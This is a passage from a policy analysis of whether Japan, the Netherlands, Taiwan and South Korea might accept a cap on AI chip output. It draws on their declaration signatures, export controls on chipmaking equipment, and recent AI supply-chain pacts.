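But 2.7 percent would be far too low for Japan. In the table, unwilling governments are four times as likely as willing ones to refuse a text. That might be true of a text about chip production, but the Paris Call does not mention chips. If 35 percent of governments willing to accept a cap and 40 percent of unwilling ones would have declined the Paris Call, Japan's refusal would only lower the chance that Japan is willing from 10 percent to about 9 percent.

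In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks needs doing, but she will earn more as a manager if she keeps this to herself until the employer hires her. She stays silent whichever task it is, so the employer can't infer the task from her silence. Similarly, Japan wants to host an AI summit and may prefer to keep its bargaining position open until then, whether it eventually favours strict rules or weak ones. If so, its lack of commitment now doesn't show which it will favour.

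South Korea's absence from the Paris Call is harder to interpret, because it may not have been invited. Its failure to join the September call for control of frontier AI is slightly more informative, because that call remained open to other leaders. Taiwan did not have a comparable choice.

The Dutch signatures on both texts suggest that the Netherlands is more comfortable than Japan with international oversight of AI developers. This is useful evidence about Dutch views on rules for models, but neither text included any measures for ASML to take.

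A future declaration could test willingness more directly by including a modest request about hardware, such as publishing how many accelerators, memory stacks or EUV machines each country's factories ship every year. Nobody could enforce a cap without those figures, so a government open to one would have some reason to agree, and a government opposed to one might refuse. Taiwan, however, could refuse simply to keep the figures from Beijing.

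## Do export controls show readiness to limit chip output?

All four governments already restrict sales of chips or chipmaking technology. Companies that violate these export controls risk prosecution, so the controls are stronger evidence of what a government will accept than a signature on a declaration. But a government can block sales to China for reasons unrelated to the dangers of AI.

### What the four governments restrict

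The table gives each government's main restriction. Huawei designs many of China's AI chips, and SMIC is China's largest foundry.

| Government | Main restriction | Reason the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, since July 2023 | Keeping the equipment out of military use |
| Netherlands | Licences for advanced chipmaking equipment, since September 2023 | Public security, especially the risk of advanced weapons |
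| Taiwan | Licences for exports to Huawei, SMIC and other listed organisations, since June 2025 | Preventing arms proliferation and protecting national security |
| South Korea | Licences for strategic goods, and checks on transfers of core chip technology | Preventing proliferation and leaks to competitors |

The Dutch controls go furthest, because they keep ASML's best machines out of China. The government let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse in 2019, and the company says it has never sent one there, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). The 2023 rule added the best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older kind that can still print advanced chips if a factory exposes the same layer several times. The government extended the rule to more DUV machines in September 2024, according to its announcement *The Netherlands expands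 export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). It added some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

Officials decide which DUV machines need a licence by how finely they print. A machine's smallest printable feature, for the purposes of the rule, is:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. ASML's immersion DUV machines, which print through a film of water, use 193-nanometre light and have an aperture of 1.35. The result is about 36 nanometres, below the rule's limit of 45. *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), the original rule, also required that a machine line up one layer with another to within 1.5 nanometres to be covered, and the 2024 extension raised that to 2.4. Neither version limits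 how many machines ASML may build.

In November 2025 the EU moved the more precise group onto its own control list. The less precise group stayed on the Dutch list, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). The Netherlands is not known to have widened its controls since.

Japan's list covers machines for cleaning, coating, etching, printing and testing chips. Exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 friendly countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but they need an individual licence to sell to China. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then trade minister, said Japan had no particular country in mind. Japan added a few more technologies in 2024, including electron microscopes for examining chips.

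Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC among 601 organisations from several countries. By late 2026 it was preparing stricter rules on AI chip sales to China, in line with American ones.

South Korea has done the least on its own initiative. Its list of strategic goods mostly follows agreements among exporting countries, and a separate law makes companies report or seek approval for transfers of "national core technologies", which include advanced memory. The most important limit on Korean HBM is a US rule that has restricted exports to China since December 2024, even when Samsung or SK Hynix makes the chips in South Korea. Seoul is not known to have adopted an equivalent rule. It is unclear how far Japan and South Korea changed their control lists during 2026.

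### What the controls have cost

Dutch officials expected companies to apply for 24 licences when the 2023 rule began and about 20 a year afterwards. They estimated that the paperwork would cost the whole industry at most 54,000 euros a year. That estimate excludes lost sales, but ASML did not expect the rule to change its 2023 revenue forecast, according to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine.

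In January 2024, ASML estimated that export restrictions would affect 10 to 15 percent of its sales to China that year. China had accounted for 29 percent of its machine sales in 2023, so the loss would have been about 3 to 4 percent of the total. Even so, ASML was selling far more to China than in 2022, before the Dutch rule, when China's share was 14 percent. Chinese chipmakers were buying the machines they could still get, and ASML was filling a backlog of their orders.

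China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), a Dutch MP's question, puts it at 33 percent in 2025 and says the company expected about 20 percent in 2026. Part of the drop may be lost business, but the share also falls when other customers buy more. To keep total revenue level with China at 20 percent, ASML would need to sell 19 percent more elsewhere. That would not be hard with TSMC and the Korean memory makers expanding so quickly.

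The biggest cost is probably the lost sales of EUV machines, which ASML never sold to China. Each machine costs well over 100 million euros, and Chinese chipmakers might have bought dozens. Nobody can measure that loss properly, because it depends on what China would have ordered and on whether ASML could have built the extra machines without delaying other customers' orders.

The 2024 extension, by contrast, cost ASML very little. It covered two models, the 1970i and 1980i, that the United States was already stopping Chinese customers from buying, according to Techzine's *Dutch government 'harmonizes' ASML restrictions with US*. The Dutch government mainly took over a decision that the US government had been making.

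The other governments' controls have not caused obvious damage either. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose to nearly half in the spring of 2024, months after Japan's controls began. Taiwan's listing of Huawei cost TSMC little business because TSMC had already stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of an American rule. Samsung probably lost some HBM sales to China after December 2024, but American policy caused that loss, so it is not evidence of what Seoul would choose.

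### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The four governments have also accepted, to different degrees, a shared policy on AI supply chains. Japan and South Korea were among the founding signatories of Pax Silica in December 2025. The Netherlands joined on 23 June 2026, and Taiwan has endorsed the principles without signing. The *Pax Silica Declaration* says that growth across the AI supply chain would bring "historic opportunity and demand for energy, critical minerals" and other inputs, and it treats this demand as something to meet.

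On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Japan and South Korea signed, along with Australia, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories call AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, although according to a footnote some of them mean artificial intelligence.

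The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), is short. The signatories "affirm" that protecting two things is a shared endeavour:

- sensitive technologies, including the means of producing them, that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage
- critical infrastructure such as ports, energy systems and data networks

The declaration is not binding and contains no penalties or deadlines. Its only practical step is to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five, including one on supply chain cooperation and another on security and resilience. Signatories also want "diversified" supply chains with fewer excessive dependencies, which Taiwan might find uncomfortable.

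Taiwan did not sign this text, and it is not known whether the United States invited it to. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact* reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official who convened the meeting, expected the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden to sign within the week, but the Netherlands is not known to have signed.

The declaration could conceivably cover dangerous AI, because the signatories define sensitive technologies partly as those whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could pose significant risks to economic and national security. Misuse might include using a model for a cyberattack. But the declaration does not mention AI systems that people cannot control, and its signatories promise to protect the supply of chips rather than limit it.

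The United States did restrict chips further on the same day. A new Commerce Department rule aims to stop companies based in China from using advanced American AI chips in other countries' data centres, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026). The rule affects sellers of computing power outside China, but whether it applies still depends on who the customer is.

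### The case that controls show willingness

The Dutch record supports a reasonable argument that these governments might accept a cap. The Netherlands has kept its most valuable company from selling its best product in a huge market for years, and it twice added to the 2023 rule. It also risked retaliation. China introduced licences for two minerals used in chipmaking shortly after the Dutch published their rule, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) treated the two events as potentially related.

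The Dutch government also acted without waiting for a global agreement. Its trade minister told parliament in March 2023 that the Netherlands would propose controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate their lists of sensitive goods. But the members decide by consensus and Russia could block the proposal, so the government also prepared a national rule (Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023)). A cap on AI chips would probably need the same readiness to start with a few key suppliers.

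Controls on machines also affect how many chips factories produce. SMIC can make AI chips without EUV, but with more steps and more defects, so China makes fewer of them than it otherwise would. The Netherlands and Japan have therefore already accepted that governments may limit chip production for security. But they have limited it only in other countries' factories, and ASML can sell TSMC a machine that it cannot sell SMIC. TSMC would probably make more chips with it.

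The system for administering these controls could also help enforce a cap on chip output. Dutch exporters have to name the end user and may have to submit the sales contract. Customs officers and technical experts already know how to tell a controlled machine from an uncontrolled one. Inspectors would need similar skills to enforce a cap, but they would also have to count what each factory made.

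### The governments' motives

Sceptics have the stronger argument about motives. In the March 2023 letter, the Dutch government gave three aims for its policy: to prevent undesirable uses such as military ones, to avoid strategic dependence on others, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. A supporter of a cap on chip output could share the first aim, but the third would be a reason to resist a cap, because ASML would have less money for research.

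American pressure explains some of the controls. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs a US House committee on China, credited the first Trump administration with pressing the Dutch to stop EUV exports (Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026)). He has a political interest in giving Washington the credit, and the Dutch have sometimes acted independently, for example over servicing machines already in China. But controls adopted to please an ally, or to stop the ally from making the decision instead, are weak evidence of how a government would respond to a danger that the ally wasn't pressing it about.

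The Netherlands has resisted American demands when they became more expensive. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban exports of all immersion DUV machines to China and further restrict servicing, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. The bill's main targets also include the Japanese lithography companies Nikon and Canon (CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*). If allies did not adopt matching controls in time, the United States could impose its own on their exports.

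Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, went to Washington in June 2026 to argue against the bill. He called it "exceptional" to take the government's concerns to Congress in this way (The Star, *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*, 2026). During the same visit he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026). The two actions are consistent, because he presented Pax Silica as an opportunity for the Dutch economy.

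In objecting to the MATCH Act, he had told parliament in May that every country was responsible for its own export controls and that such broad measures could reduce chip companies' revenue and weaken their market position. Both objections would apply more strongly to the MIRI draft, under which the United States and China would jointly set limits and chip companies would lose revenue in every market.

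### How a company can lose a market and still grow

Export controls and caps also affect a company's sales very differently. An export control lets a chipmaker sell as many chips as it can make and its permitted customers want, while a cap lets it sell to anyone but only up to a fixed total.

The table shows an invented chipmaker that is expanding its factories. Customers in allied countries want more chips every year, while demand in a rival country stays at 30 units. The export control bans all sales to the rival, and the cap limits output to the first year's level of 100 units.

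| Year | Factory capacity | Allied demand | Sales with no limits | Sales with the rival banned | Sales under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 115 | 120 | 115 | 100 |
| 3 | 150 | 170 | 150 | 150 | 100 |
| Total | 370 | 365 | 370 | 345 | 300 |

In the first year, the company loses a fifth of its sales to the ban and nothing to the cap. By the third year, allied customers want more than it can make, so the ban no longer reduces its sales, while the cap reduces them by a third. Over the three years, the company loses 7 percent of its sales to the ban and 19 percent to the cap, and the gap would keep widening as long as demand grew.

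TSMC had a very similar experience. Huawei was its second-largest customer in 2019, with about 14 percent of revenue, before the American rule ended those sales in September 2020. TSMC kept growing because other customers took the capacity. Its shipments rose about 40 percent, from the equivalent of 10.1 million large wafers in 2019 to 14.2 million in 2021. A cap at the 2019 level would have prohibited that increase.

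The example assumes that allied demand grows quickly. If it stopped growing after the first year, total demand would stay at 110 units. From the second year on, the company would lose sales of 30 units a year under the ban, but only 10 under the cap. Export controls are therefore a better test of willingness to limit output in a weak market than in the present shortage. ASML's older DUV machines come closest to such a test, because many of the factories that want them are in China. That may explain why the Dutch are defending those sales so firmly after giving up EUV sales to China.

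The governments also seem to expect allied demand to keep growing. James Huang, who chairs Taiwan's trade promotion agency, said in Manila in September 2026 that every country was trying to build its own AI infrastructure and that Taiwan could help, according to *Pax Silica could boost Taiwan-Philippines tech ties, Taiwan trade chief says* (2026). "We support almost every country in the world," he said. Expecting that growth makes it easier for officials to give up some Chinese customers.

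A cap might conflict with the controls. The MIRI draft depends on China's cooperation, whereas the controls are meant to keep China behind. *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reported that American diplomats want advanced chips to stay with "trusted partners". If the controls succeed, China would have less capacity to cheat on a cap but more reason to refuse one that kept it behind.

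### What would count as better evidence

An export control would be much better evidence that a government is willing to limit chip output if the government adopted it because of the danger of AI itself. None of the four is known to have done this. The Dutch explanatory note of 2023 mentions weapons of mass destruction and, more vaguely, other significant long-term implications for public security. A minister could stretch that wording to include loss of control of AI, but nobody in the government is known to have tried. Dutch interest in "compute governance" is closer to a concern about AI itself, but so far officials are only exploring the subject.

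Controls on friendly buyers would also help show whether governments are ready to limit chip output, because those buyers pose no military threat. Under the Dutch rule, ASML needs permission to export listed machines anywhere outside the EU, including to TSMC in Taiwan and Intel in the United States. The Dutch government can judge each sale, but it says it does so to check who will receive the machine and how it will be used. It is not known to have refused a sale to an allied chipmaker. Japan deliberately made its export procedure easier for friendly countries.

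Taiwan has restricted chip exports to a country that was not a military rival, but for reasons other than AI. In September 2025 it announced controls on exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office under pressure from Beijing. Taiwan suspended the controls within days. It also bars TSMC from using its newest processes abroad, even in the United States, an ally, but it does this to keep production in Taiwan.

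The nearest precedent is a US rule, published by the outgoing Biden administration in January 2025, that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import, including partners such as Israel, Singapore and Poland. Officials justified it partly by the dangers of advanced models, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. But the rule would not have capped world output, because the United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could have bought unlimited chips. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

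Without a new treaty, the Dutch government could give better evidence that it is ready to limit chip output. The 2023 rule lets the minister attach conditions to an export licence. A minister worried about losing control of AI could require an allied foundry such as TSMC to report how many accelerators it makes with ASML's machines. This condition would only measure production, without limiting it, and it might not survive a challenge under EU law. It would still suggest a wider concern, because a government concerned solely with China would have little reason to impose it on TSMC. No Dutch minister is known to have proposed it.
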